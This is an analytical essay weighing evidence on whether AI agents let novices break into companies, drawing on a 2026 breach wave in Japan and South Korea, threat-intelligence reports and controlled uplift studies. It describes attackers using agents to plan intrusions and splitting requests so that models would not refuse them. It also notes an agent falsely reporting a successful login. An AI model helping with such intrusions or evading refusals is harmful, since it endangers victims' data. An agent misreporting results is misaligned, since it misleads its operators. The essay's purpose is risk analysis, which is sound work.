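Choi comes closest to arguing that AI lowers the bar. He said that even "ordinary users with malicious intent" can ask a general-purpose model to look for weaknesses, and that the model will do much of the work. This is plausible, especially for models that rarely refuse. But Choi was describing what people could do, and he did not say that anyone had identified such a user behind these attacks.

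Sugiura told @IT that AI agents had overtaken the typical security engineer at breaking into systems. If he is right, a company can no longer assume that its website is safe because an average engineer would fail to break in. Agents could also make beginners much more capable attackers, provided that beginners can get most of that performance out of them. But an attacker doesn't need an engineer's skill to break into a site with an easily exploited flaw. How much the agents' ability mattered in these attacks depends on how hard the flaws were to exploit, which most of the victims haven't disclosed.

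John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, had said in September that we can assume all attackers use AI in some way and benefit from it. His statement supports the argument against the claim that AI lowers the bar for beginners at least as well as the argument for it, because if everyone uses AI, investigators will find traces of it in both expert and amateur attacks.

### The doubts in Japan

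Nawa, the most cautious of the specialists, said he could not confirm enough evidence to attribute the incidents to AI or to one group attacking everyone at once. He thought the damage had more to do with how companies share data and access. For example, a contractor may maintain a client's systems remotely and keep copies of the client's records after the contract ends. The client can then check all of its current systems and still lose data from a system it has forgotten about.

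This explains very well why one break-in can hurt many companies. It explains less well why so many break-ins came to light at about the same time, although Nawa also warned that attacks announced close together did not necessarily happen close together.

Kawaguchi, who heads the company Kawaguchi Sekkei, guessed that attackers had used some kind of AI to probe and attack many sites, but said he had no evidence. He put more weight on the faults, which had existed for months or years, and thought the victims had been lucky that nobody had targeted them earlier. Ueno objected to how people were talking about the attacks, because a company that blames AI may never look for its own mistakes. According to 田渕, the specialists agreed that the attackers got in the same ways as before.

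All of these interviews took place before GMO announced on 19 October that it had found ARTEX on a server aimed at Japanese companies. Nawa also answered a day before CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean banks. It would be unfair to quote Nawa or Kawaguchi as if they had seen this evidence and rejected it.

The new evidence gives Kawaguchi's guess some of the support it lacked. It also provides the grounds Nawa lacked, at least for some of the eight companies that had announced leaks and appeared on GMO's target lists. His caution is still reasonable for the rest of the attacks. Ueno's warning hardly depends on the evidence, since a company can neglect its own mistakes whether or not the attacker used AI.

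Later commentators mostly accepted that AI had played a part and turned to what it had changed:

- The economist Yukio Noguchi argued on 25 October that AI had made attacks easier and so brought out weaknesses the internet had always had. His article is *AI悪用のサイバー攻撃が急増→｢全弾迎撃｣は不可能に* (Noguchi, 2026).
- Yoshikawa's *サイバー攻撃者がAI利用で｢手間｣を減らす* (2026) appeared on 30 October. Its introduction, which the publisher labels as AI-written, describes most of the weaknesses as long-known types and gives the reduced effort of attacking as one reason for the wave.
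- On 5 November, Ishii (2026), in *相次ぐ大規模情報流出､サイバー攻撃にAIが加わると何が変わるのか？*, wrote that AI had rapidly increased the efficiency and range of attacks, so that being small or unknown no longer protects a company.
- The same day, Masaaki Taira, the ruling party's cybersecurity chief, gave an interview to the magazine Toyo Keizai under the headline *｢誰もがハッカーになれる｣サイバーパンデミック前夜* (2026), which begins with the words "anyone can become a hacker".

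Yoshikawa and Ishii describe less work for each attack and more targets, which is scale uplift. Noguchi's "easier" could mean scale or skill uplift. Taira's headline is clearly about skill, but his example in the interview is a September 2025 campaign in which suspected Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code. The campaign shows that an AI can carry out much of an attack. But government hackers are unlikely to be beginners, so the example supports Taira's claim about "anyone" only if a beginner could have started the campaign equally well.

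### How both can be the cause

Meyers told Moon that AI "gave the attacker the ability to pull off these attacks", and that poor security on the banks' systems let the attacks succeed. He suggested that a bank that tested only its central systems would have left the ones its employees use exposed.

This is not contradictory, because if a break-in needs both an old fault and AI, removing either one prevents it. Attributing more to old faults therefore does not leave less for AI, though people often argue as if it did. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the same beginner attacks two kinds of neglected website.

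| Invented case | Chance of a break-in with older tools | Chance with an AI agent | Chance with an agent after the company repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that older tools tend to miss | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Fault that older tools often find | 16% | 20% | 1% |

At a site with the fault that older tools miss, removing the AI agent would prevent 90% of the break-ins, and repairing the fault would prevent 95%. These figures add up to 185%, so the break-ins can't be divided into a percentage due to AI and a percentage due to weak security. Meyers and Ueno could both be completely right about such a site.

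Fixing the flaw that older tools often find still prevents 95% of the break-ins, but removing the agent prevents only 20%, because the beginner would usually have got in without it. In this case Meyers would be wrong to say that AI made the attack possible, even if the agent carried out every step.

The age of a fault is therefore a poor guide to uplift. A ten-year-old fault may have survived because scanners miss it, while every free program may easily find one that appeared last week. Uplift depends on how hard the fault was for a beginner with older tools, and "the same ways in as before" covers both easy and hard faults.

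The example also shows why security specialists are right to keep stressing the basics. Repairing the fault works well in both rows of the table, and it is the only thing there that the company controls. But this advice doesn't show how much AI helps attackers, because it would be just as good if AI had increased every beginner's chances tenfold.

### Why old faults broke open now

Kawaguchi's point about luck helps the case that AI was a cause. If the faults had been there for years, they can't by themselves explain why so many companies lost data in the same few months.

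瀬治山's figures suggest that the change was large. He counted 62 leaks of personal data through Japanese organisations' web systems in 2024, 84 in 2025, 38 in the first half of 2026, and 81 from July to 6 October 2026. The rate was about 1.5 a week in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2025, and almost six a week afterwards. He counted a breach at a supplier only once, however many of its clients announced it, so duplicate announcements don't explain the jump, and it is far too big to be chance.

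There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. He included only incidents that he thought resembled the current wave, which tends to favor recent cases. He also counted announcements, which can come long after the attacks.

Even so, a real rise seems likely, and a sudden improvement in attackers' tools would explain it well. ARTEX probably came out too late in July to have started it, but attackers could have used other AI agents, or a method that needs no AI, such as running a script against many similar sites. A large number of passwords may also have gone on sale, which is close to what Nishio proposed.

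### The stolen-login explanation

Nishio said that login details for almost all of the victim companies went on sale just before the attacks. Criminals often get such details with malicious software that copies saved passwords from an employee's computer, then sell the passwords to other criminals, who can log in as that employee.

If most of the attackers logged in with passwords they had bought, that weakens the claim that AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals. Buying a password and typing it into a login page takes even less skill than running an SQL injection tool. Even if all the attackers were beginners, they could have done this without AI.

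How much an AI agent could help would depend on whose login the attacker bought. An administrator can often download the entire customer list with an ordinary export function, and 瀬治山 found one victim that described the misuse of such a function. A customer's login normally shows only that customer's data, so the buyer would still have to find a flaw that exposed other people's records. An agent might help a great deal with finding one.

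Nishio's observation could be true without explaining the attacks, because large companies have many employees and some of their passwords may be on sale at almost any time. Testing whether the sales matter would require comparing the victims with similar companies that were not hacked. Suppose that 90% of the victims had logins on sale in the month before the attack. The sales would be strong evidence if only 20% of the other companies also had logins on sale, but very weak evidence if 85% did. The evidence would be stronger still if the victims' logs contained signs that the attackers had used the accounts on sale.

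The companies' own explanations support Nishio only slightly. Passwords were the cause in four of the 16 leaks that 瀬治山 could classify, far fewer than "almost all", though they may also have caused many of the leaks that companies did not explain.

瀬治山's method also makes stolen logins look rarer than they are. He left out cases in which criminals tricked hotel staff into giving away access to booking systems, and cases in which they tried passwords leaked from one service on accounts at another, because he thought different groups were behind them. He may be right about that, but without those cases his figures don't show how common password theft was in Japan as a whole.

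The attackers' searches of whole websites are harder to reconcile with Nishio's explanation, because someone who had bought an administrator's password would rarely need them. But 瀬治山 also found that attackers used weak administrator passwords in some cases, so the wave may have been a mixture of the two.

Stolen logins seem unlikely to be the main cause of the South Korean bank hacks, because regulators there did not list bought passwords among the main types of breach.

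### Who gains from each explanation

Many of the people who explained these attacks to the public, including those at CrowdStrike, S&J and GMO, also sell protection against such attacks, and fear of AI is good for their business. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ checks customers' AI systems and advertises its own AI platform for defence. Moon reported that South Korean banks had promised to spend more on AI-powered security after the thefts.

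The people who emphasise basic security also have commercial interests. Nawa advises organisations that are dealing with break-ins, and a company that worries about old faults may pay someone to look for them. GMO's security business can profit from either explanation, because it sells both AI security and ordinary inspections. Commercial interest is therefore a poor way to choose between the two sides, but it is a good reason to separate what a company found from how it interprets the finding. A security company would seriously risk its reputation by falsely reporting that ARTEX was on a server, but would risk little by making a sweeping remark about a new era.

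Meyers's company would presumably benefit if banks believed that only advanced products can stop AI attacks, yet he told them to test neglected systems and fix basic problems. This makes him somewhat more believable, though fixing basic problems can also be a paid service.

AI companies have an interest too. On 28 September, before the bank thefts, Ichida (2026) pointed out in *AIの「脅威」を語るのは誰か* that the companies whose leaders warn about AI's dangers also hold most of the information about incidents. This problem applies to these hacks. The companies whose models the attackers used may have records of the attackers' requests, but outsiders mostly learn what the companies decide to publish.

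Victims have the most obvious reason to blame AI. Regulators and customers may be more lenient with a bank or shop that seems unlucky because it was hacked with unprecedented AI than with one that seems careless because it left a flaw in a web page unfixed.

Attackers broke into a service that customers of the wider GMO group used for automatic currency trading. On 25 October the group's head, Masatoshi Kumagai, wrote that AI can now search for weaknesses and carry out a break-in on its own after simple instructions, and called the attack on his company a symbol of this. He also asked the government to use its new legal powers to disable attackers' systems. Critics replied that he had given no evidence that AI was involved, according to 岡田 (2026) in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請 「責任転嫁では」SNSで批判も*.

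Kumagai denied that he was shifting responsibility to the state. In the same post, he admitted that GMO's own hackers had warned the team running the service about problems, and that the team had not dealt with them thoroughly or quickly enough. The attackers claimed on a website that they had got in through badly chosen settings. GMO has not confirmed this, and criminals' claims are unreliable, but Okada noted that, if true, it would mean the company had failed at basic security.

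Kumagai apologised for the security failings at a press conference on 2 November, ケータイ Watch reported in *GMO熊谷代表が情報流出を謝罪、セキュリティ不備やSNS対応陳謝* (2026). The event lasted three and a half hours, and 本田 (2026) complained in *【組織の重大欠陥】侵入口も原因も不明､2カ月半放置された理由も調査中…GMOは明らかに優先順位を間違えている* that it had dwelt on Kumagai's view of life and the difficulties of the AI era, while the attackers' entry point and the cause were still unknown.

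The dates make AI look less important than Kumagai suggested. セカヤサAIブログ's *お名前.com デスクトップクラウド事案の概要と評価* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the attackers entered customers' servers on 5 August. GMO found the malicious program on 20 October, eleven weeks later. The same newspaper reported that an in-house expert had warned of a flaw in April 2024 and that GMO had left it unfixed for more than two years. Nobody has shown publicly that the attackers used that flaw. An AI agent might explain how the attackers got in so easily, but not why GMO took so long to notice them.

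## Other intrusions by low-skilled attackers, with and without AI

Some people with little skill could already break into large companies before AI agents existed. Teenagers did it in 2015 and again in 2021 and 2022. An unskilled bank thief with an agent is therefore weaker evidence that AI lowers the bar than it seems. More recently, investigators have described several attackers who relied on AI for work they apparently couldn't do themselves, but have also found experienced criminals and government hackers using the same tools.

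### Teenagers without AI

In October 2015, attackers stole the records of 156,959 customers from TalkTalk, a British phone and internet company. They used SQL injection on old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired when it bought Tiscali's British business in 2009. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined TalkTalk £400,000 a year after the attack. The regulator found that the database software behind the pages was out of date, that a fix had been available for more than three years, and that somebody had already exploited the same weakness in July 2015.

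A court heard that a 16-year-old boy had used ready-made software to find the weakness in a website. He admitted hacking offences and said he had been showing off to his friends. Other people also attacked the site, and two young men were jailed in 2018 for their part. The judge spoke of the two men's extraordinary talent, so not everyone involved should be treated as a beginner.

That theft exposed more people than all 16 breaches that South Korean regulators had counted by mid-October 2026. If the bank with the SQL injection weakness was as badly protected as TalkTalk, its attacker could probably have breached it without an AI agent. But TalkTalk was only one company, so it doesn't show that a beginner could have breached several banks in a few days.

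The hacking group Lapsus$, several of whose members were teenagers, breached many companies quickly. Its victims in 2021 and 2022 included Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Uber. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and security experts, heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals for its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023).

The Board found that Lapsus$ mostly used simple methods. Its members bought stolen passwords, paid employees for access, and took over people's phone numbers to receive their login codes. Sometimes they sent an employee repeated login requests until the employee approved one. Companies that used stronger login checks than text-message codes and quickly noticed unusual account activity resisted these attacks better.

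Lapsus$ therefore shows that a small group could break into a series of rich, well-staffed companies without AI agents or advanced technical methods. However, its members were skilled at deceiving people, and their age doesn't make them novices. Similar groups have since done serious damage. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported that two members of Scattered Spider, another group known for tricking employees, received prison sentences of five and a half years in July 2026. Their 2024 attack on Transport for London disrupted 148 systems and cost £29 million.

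So even before AI agents, attackers needed little skill if they found an easy fault in a website or could talk an employee into helping. Neither case shows that a beginner could exploit the faults that ordinary scanners tend to miss. Tricking employees instead doesn't work well for an attacker who doesn't speak their language, and the bank attacker may not have spoken it.

### The FortiGate break-ins

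The case that best matches the claim about low-skilled criminals comes from outside Asia. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that apparently wanted money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

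The attacker searched for FortiGate devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices' software. The devices store passwords and a description of the network behind them, which the attacker used to get further inside. At several organisations, the attacker then stole every login in the central system that manages employees' accounts. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

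AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. It had unusually good evidence because the attacker had left attack plans, notes and the source code of custom tools on a publicly accessible server. The code looked like AI output that nobody had improved. It contained comments that merely repeated function names, its formatting was more polished than its functionality, and it failed in unusual situations.

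The notes reveal more because they record what went wrong. The attacker tried to exploit several known software flaws, but the victims had installed the fixes, closed the relevant connections or were running versions on which the attack didn't work. AWS concluded that the attacker could run standard tools but couldn't fix a failed attack or think of another approach. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually gave up and moved on to another target. In one case, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems.

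These failures show the limits of the attacker's own ability, which a list of installed tools can't show. Investigators have published no comparable evidence about the South Korean bank attacker.

AI's contribution is harder to judge. Programs that try common passwords on thousands of devices are much older than language models, so a patient beginner could probably have got into hundreds of FortiGate devices without AI. Taking over the central login system of an unfamiliar network is more difficult. The attacker used free tools for that too, but AI supplied plans and commands. A beginner relying on tutorials instead would often have struggled to adapt them to each network.

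AWS counted more than 600 devices in the first step, where AI probably mattered least. That figure overstates the number of victims, because some organisations had several devices. For the second step, the takeovers inside the networks, AWS wrote only of "multiple organizations". There were fewer of these takeovers, but they are better evidence that AI made the attackers more capable.

Someone using ARTEX may not have the same limits as this attacker. In this campaign, AI wrote plans and tools, and the person seems to have got stuck whenever something didn't go as planned. ARTEX can handle some of those surprises itself. A similar beginner with an agent and a better model might have got further by October, although a well-defended network could still have stopped both.

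### Criminals who depended on Claude

Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, so it can more easily notice dependence on AI than an investigator who finds only a finished tool. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a ransomware seller in Britain who charged between $400 and $1,200 for his products. The company judged that without Claude he could not have written the encryption or the parts that hide the program from security software. He also seemed unable to fix problems without Claude's help.

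If that is right, AI gave him an ability he lacked. But he made tools for other criminals, and the case doesn't include any break-ins of his own. His customers gained less, because people with little skill could rent ransomware from specialists long before chatbots could write it.

The same report gives a clearer example of dependence on AI, among North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without Claude, yet their employers were satisfied with the work. Anthropic illustrates this with questions such as how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a smiley means, but it labels them as simulated, so readers don't see the actual evidence. The case is only indirect evidence about hacking because the jobs were ordinary programming, which an AI can help with openly and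 without time pressure.

The report's best-known case involved a much more capable person. A criminal used Claude Code in a data-theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude Code made many decisions, including which data to take and how to word the threats. But Anthropic called the operation sophisticated, and the criminal had given Claude Code a file describing his preferred methods, much as the bank attacker did a year later.

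Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what would once have taken "maybe a team of sophisticated actors", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He was talking about a sophisticated person using an agent, so the case is good evidence of scale uplift, though news coverage could easily give the impression that an amateur was responsible.

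A year later, Anthropic went further in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One heading states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The report gives the example of one French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in spring 2026 and broke into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it successfully on at least four sites.

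If the hacktivist was a beginner, this would be a stronger example of AI raising an attacker's abilities than the FortiGate case, because free hacking tools don't normally include attacks on undocumented flaws. Anthropic says AI turned a "low-level" hacktivist into something like a state-backed group, but it supports this mainly by describing what the person achieved with AI. It reports no failures like those in the FortiGate attacker's notes, and no elementary questions like those the North Korean workers asked. The evidence could also fit a good programmer who was new to hacking, or an experienced hacker who worked alone.

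Anthropic says it measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. All three describe the operation rather than the attacker's skill, so a large uplift could mean either that a novice became dangerous or that an expert became more productive.

Two other cases in the report show how easily a short description of an attacker can mislead:

- **Students in China.** Two members of an espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates. That might suggest novices, but they were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.
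- **Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion group.** In one break-in they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They were experienced criminals, yet Anthropic found that such operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI.

The ShinyHunters case also complicates the distinction between novices and experts. Someone may be very good at extortion but know little about cloud computing. AI can give that person a new ability, so skill uplift isn't limited to people who are new to crime.

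### Skilled attackers with the same tools

The most useful comparison with the bank attacker is a campaign that the security company Hunt.io reported in July 2026, before ARTEX came out. In June, its researchers had found an open directory on a server in Hong Kong, with attack notes in Chinese. The company's report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek*, describes how Claude Code ran the commands while a DeepSeek model did the reasoning.

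 Hunt.io's report counts 2,431 files in the directory, including malicious programs, stolen data and copies of real login pages.

The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two Taiwanese companies. They had also scanned more than 5,890 government computers in ten countries. They had two AI products but still used older software where it worked, such as sqlmap for SQL injection against the Thai system.

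CrowdStrike also found an open directory, a server in Hong Kong, instructions for Claude Code, a DeepSeek model and Chinese text in the bank case. Hunt.io rated these operators as intermediate to advanced, but CrowdStrike thought the bank attacker had little technical skill. Both ratings may be correct, but the setup alone can't explain why they differ.

Hunt.io's rating has its own weakness. Hunt.io based it on attack programs written for particular software versions, malware for several kinds of computer, and the use of AI during attacks. AWS also found a large and varied set of custom tools on the FortiGate attacker's server, and noted that this would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers, but AI had written those tools for somebody with limited ability. Hunt.io's other findings are more persuasive, such as a network of 13 servers, some of which the operators had maintained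 for weeks.

Records on another exposed server showed that somebody had scanned millions of targets for one publicly known flaw and successfully exploited it more than 900 times. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) says the operator used Claude Code to support and organise the work. The operator scanned indiscriminately, but then sorted the victims, checked the stolen data and concentrated on selected victims. This judgement suggests some experience, although a model could have helped with it.

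What attackers did before they had the tool is better evidence of their skill. On 21 October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* reported that a group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX in an attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese government and has traced its activity to 2021, five years before ARTEX existed.

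The attackers used stolen credentials from ConnectWise's backup service to reach its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reported that the attackers' AI agents tried to sign in at more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said most of the targeting failed but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", without giving a number.

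In several cases the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Its sign-in attempts reached 2,900 a minute. These figures suggest that AI helped a group that could already hack to attack at a larger scale, but Microsoft could not compare them with the same campaign run without ARTEX.

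Parts of the campaign look clumsy. Nearly 98% of the sign-in activity returned a message that the account was locked, and 48 accounts each had more than 1,000 failed attempts. An investigator who saw only this traffic might have guessed that a beginner had left a program running. Microsoft could avoid that mistake because it linked the addresses to a group it already knew.

By late November, Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX. Five are Chinese or North Korean groups with government links. One of these, Salt Typhoon, didn't need ARTEX to become dangerous, since US agencies blame it for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, as Greig noted. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that the sixth group, Storm-3358, is financially motivated and began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October, but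 a profit motive doesn't mean its members are beginners.

### Which attackers become known

These cases are not a random sample, and the way investigators find attackers affects the kind of attacker they find. We therefore can't use the cases to estimate what share of AI-assisted attackers are novices.

| Case | How investigators learned about it | Their view of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate devices | Files on the attacker's exposed server | Low to medium skill |
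| British ransomware seller | His use of Claude and his advertisements | Dependent on AI |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | The attacker's use of Claude | Sophisticated |
| French-speaking hacktivist | The attacker's use of Claude | Low-level before AI |
| Government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand | Files on the attackers' exposed servers | Intermediate to advanced |
| Storm-0940 | Sign-in records and earlier knowledge of the group | Experienced, with government links |

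Reports based on attackers' exposed servers, like the one on the bank attacker, are more likely to feature careless attackers, because those who secure their servers leave researchers much less to report. Novices who fail are also mostly missing from reports, because website owners have no theft to announce and often no reason to investigate when an intruder doesn't get in.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts each attempt one break-in with an AI agent, and a case becomes public only if the attacker succeeds and leaves a server exposed. Novices succeed 2% of the time and experts 50%. Half the successful novices leave their servers exposed, but only a tenth of the successful experts do.

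| Invented case | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a break-in | 900 | 100 |
| Succeed | 18 | 50 |
| Succeed and become known | 9 | 5 |

Novices account for 9 of the 14 public cases, or nearly two-thirds, although they carried out only about a quarter of the successful break-ins. None of the public reports cover the 882 novices who failed. Novices with agents are not the main threat and they usually fail, but someone who read all 14 reports might conclude the opposite.

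Other sources have different biases. Microsoft names groups that it can recognise from one attack to the next, which favours established organisations over a beginner who attacks a few websites and stops. Its list of six ARTEX users therefore doesn't show that most users work for governments. Anthropic sees only people who use its models, and it says its 2026 cases are the most notable rather than typical misuse. The evidence on older cases is also biased, because much of what we know about TalkTalk and Lapsus$ comes from people the police caught.

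The FortiGate case is well documented, and it is enough on its own to show that a person of limited ability can get deep into some companies' networks with AI's help. But because of how such cases are selected, no number of them can show how often novices succeed or whether they have become more successful.

AI companies could help answer that. Anthropic, for example, could take a random sample of the accounts it bans for hacking, including those whose users failed, and publish how skilled each user seemed and how far each one got. The sample would still miss people who use other companies' models or run open models privately.

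## Controlled tests of what AI adds to an attacker's skill

Unlike a case report, an experiment can show how the same attacker would have done without AI. In a randomised trial with 157 people, chatbots from 2025 gave novices little measurable help with hacking. A few months later, researchers gave an AI agent the same challenges, and it solved them all for less than $20 in total. These results make it much more plausible that a beginner with an agent could break into a poorly protected company. But nobody seems to have published a trial in which novices use such agents, or one in which they attack live websites with and without AI.

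### Novices with and without a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Half of the participants had access to AI, and the other half worked without it. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included novices and people with technical backgrounds. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack on a practice system. The AI models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available when the trial began.

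On the easiest chain, the share of participants who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

AI may still have had an effect, which a trial this small could easily miss. Suppose 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without, and 48% of the first group finished the easiest chain, against 30% of the second. Only the 18-point gap comes from the trial. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits such a result reasonably well, would run from about −3 to +39 points. So AI might have done nothing, or it might have more than doubled the novices' success rate. Reliably detecting a true gap of 18 points would take about 110 novices in each group, which is more people than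 the whole trial had.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though chance could explain these differences too. The comparison covers only people who finished, so the novice figure may understate the time saved if AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic knowledge or the motivation to keep going, rather than making every step easier. But half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and two-fifths of those people needed at least three follow-ups. The Chinese models that criminals mostly connect to ARTEX seem to refuse much less often, so the trial may understate how much a chatbot without such guardrails would have helped.

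### The same challenges with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the trial's challenges using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in mainly when a process stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete such tasks.

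This was not a trial, but its results can be compared with those of the earlier one, in which almost all participants failed the harder challenges when given eight hours. If a novice could get the same results from the agent as RAND's researchers did, the uplift on those challenges would be close to 100 percentage points.

There are several reasons to expect somewhat less:

- The people running the agent were researchers. They knew what a finished attack looked like and could recognise when the program had got stuck.
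- At least one run was easier than the challenge people had faced, because one model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the target.
- It is unclear how often the agent would fail if it tried each challenge many times.

The models had also improved since the trial, and an agent that could run commands had replaced a chatbot that could only give advice. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. This hardly matters for judging the bank hacks, because the attacker had both a 2026 model and an agent.

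An effect this large could be confirmed on one kind of website with only twenty people. Suppose ten novices attacked a copy of a neglected website with an agent, and another ten used a free scanner and an SQL injection tool. If eight of the first group and one of the second got in, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone would be less than 1%. Researchers could then repeat the test with a fault that the older tools find easily.

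### Results from hacking competitions

Most of these studies use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Capture-the-flag competitions provide much more data than trials, but the players choose whether to use AI.

The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. Experienced teams with agents did considerably better than those without, while less skilled teams with agents did worse, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more. The Hack The Box result fits the suspicion that experts get more out of an agent because they know when it is going wrong. But the weaker teams that chose to use agents may have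 differed from other weak teams in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that agents hindered them.

In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of competition data from Carnegie Mellon University, covering hundreds of thousands of people. In 2026, players first solved a hard challenge in a median time of five minutes. They interpret the data as showing that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. That is close to what the claim about low-skilled criminals requires, but the data come from student exercises, which are designed to be solvable, unlike company websites.

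*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a student who started with no hacking experience and used an AI agent on five challenges from a national competition. The study compared the student's results with those of 29 earlier contestants. The work lasted almost a year, so the student was learning throughout, and one person's results can't show how much was due to the agent rather than to practice or talent.

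### Why an agent's own success is not uplift

Governments and AI companies mostly test AI agents working alone, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. These tests give a rough idea of what a novice could do with the same agent, because in principle the novice only has to state a goal and let the agent work. But they don't show how much the AI adds, because they don't measure how well the novice would have done with older tools.

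People can also get much less help from a model than its test scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The models did well on written biology tests, but 5.2% of the participants with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

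That result is a good reason to distrust test scores for a chatbot, but a weaker reason to distrust them for an agent that hacks websites. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. ARTEX runs the commands itself, so its user has fewer chances to make mistakes.

Some researchers try to estimate uplift from benchmark scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) first estimates how an attack would go with little or no AI, then asks security experts how much a given benchmark result should change those estimates. The experts give ranges to show their uncertainty, but the link between a score and an attacker's success remains a matter of judgment. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight attack tasks that a beginner might plausibly try, and studied whether models from mid-2025 would help when the request was split into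 harmless-looking pieces. This tests how easily a novice can get help, but the novice may still not know how to use it.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

The best test on a real network involved an agent called ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten security professionals and seven AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The comparison covered up to ten hours of work by each. They all started with an account with a student's access rights, and they earned points for each valid finding based on its technical difficulty and the damage an attacker could do with it.

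| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler research agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

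The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck early. The professionals were few and varied a lot, so the exact ranking means little, but an agent that can compete with them is probably far ahead of an unaided novice.

The program around the model mattered as much as the model. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five professionals, Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none. On ordinary capture-the-flag puzzles, ARTEMIS did barely better than CyAgent with the same model. Its advantage was in organising long tasks across many machines, which the puzzles don't require. Like ARTEMIS, ARTEX divides its work among agents, so a test of DeepSeek in a simple program may be a poor guide to what DeepSeek can do inside ARTEX.

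ARTEMIS had weaknesses that would matter to a novice. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. A professional would notice this immediately, but a beginner might believe the report and waste hours. Someone stealing customer records needs this judgment less, because it is fairly obvious whether the agent has obtained a database.

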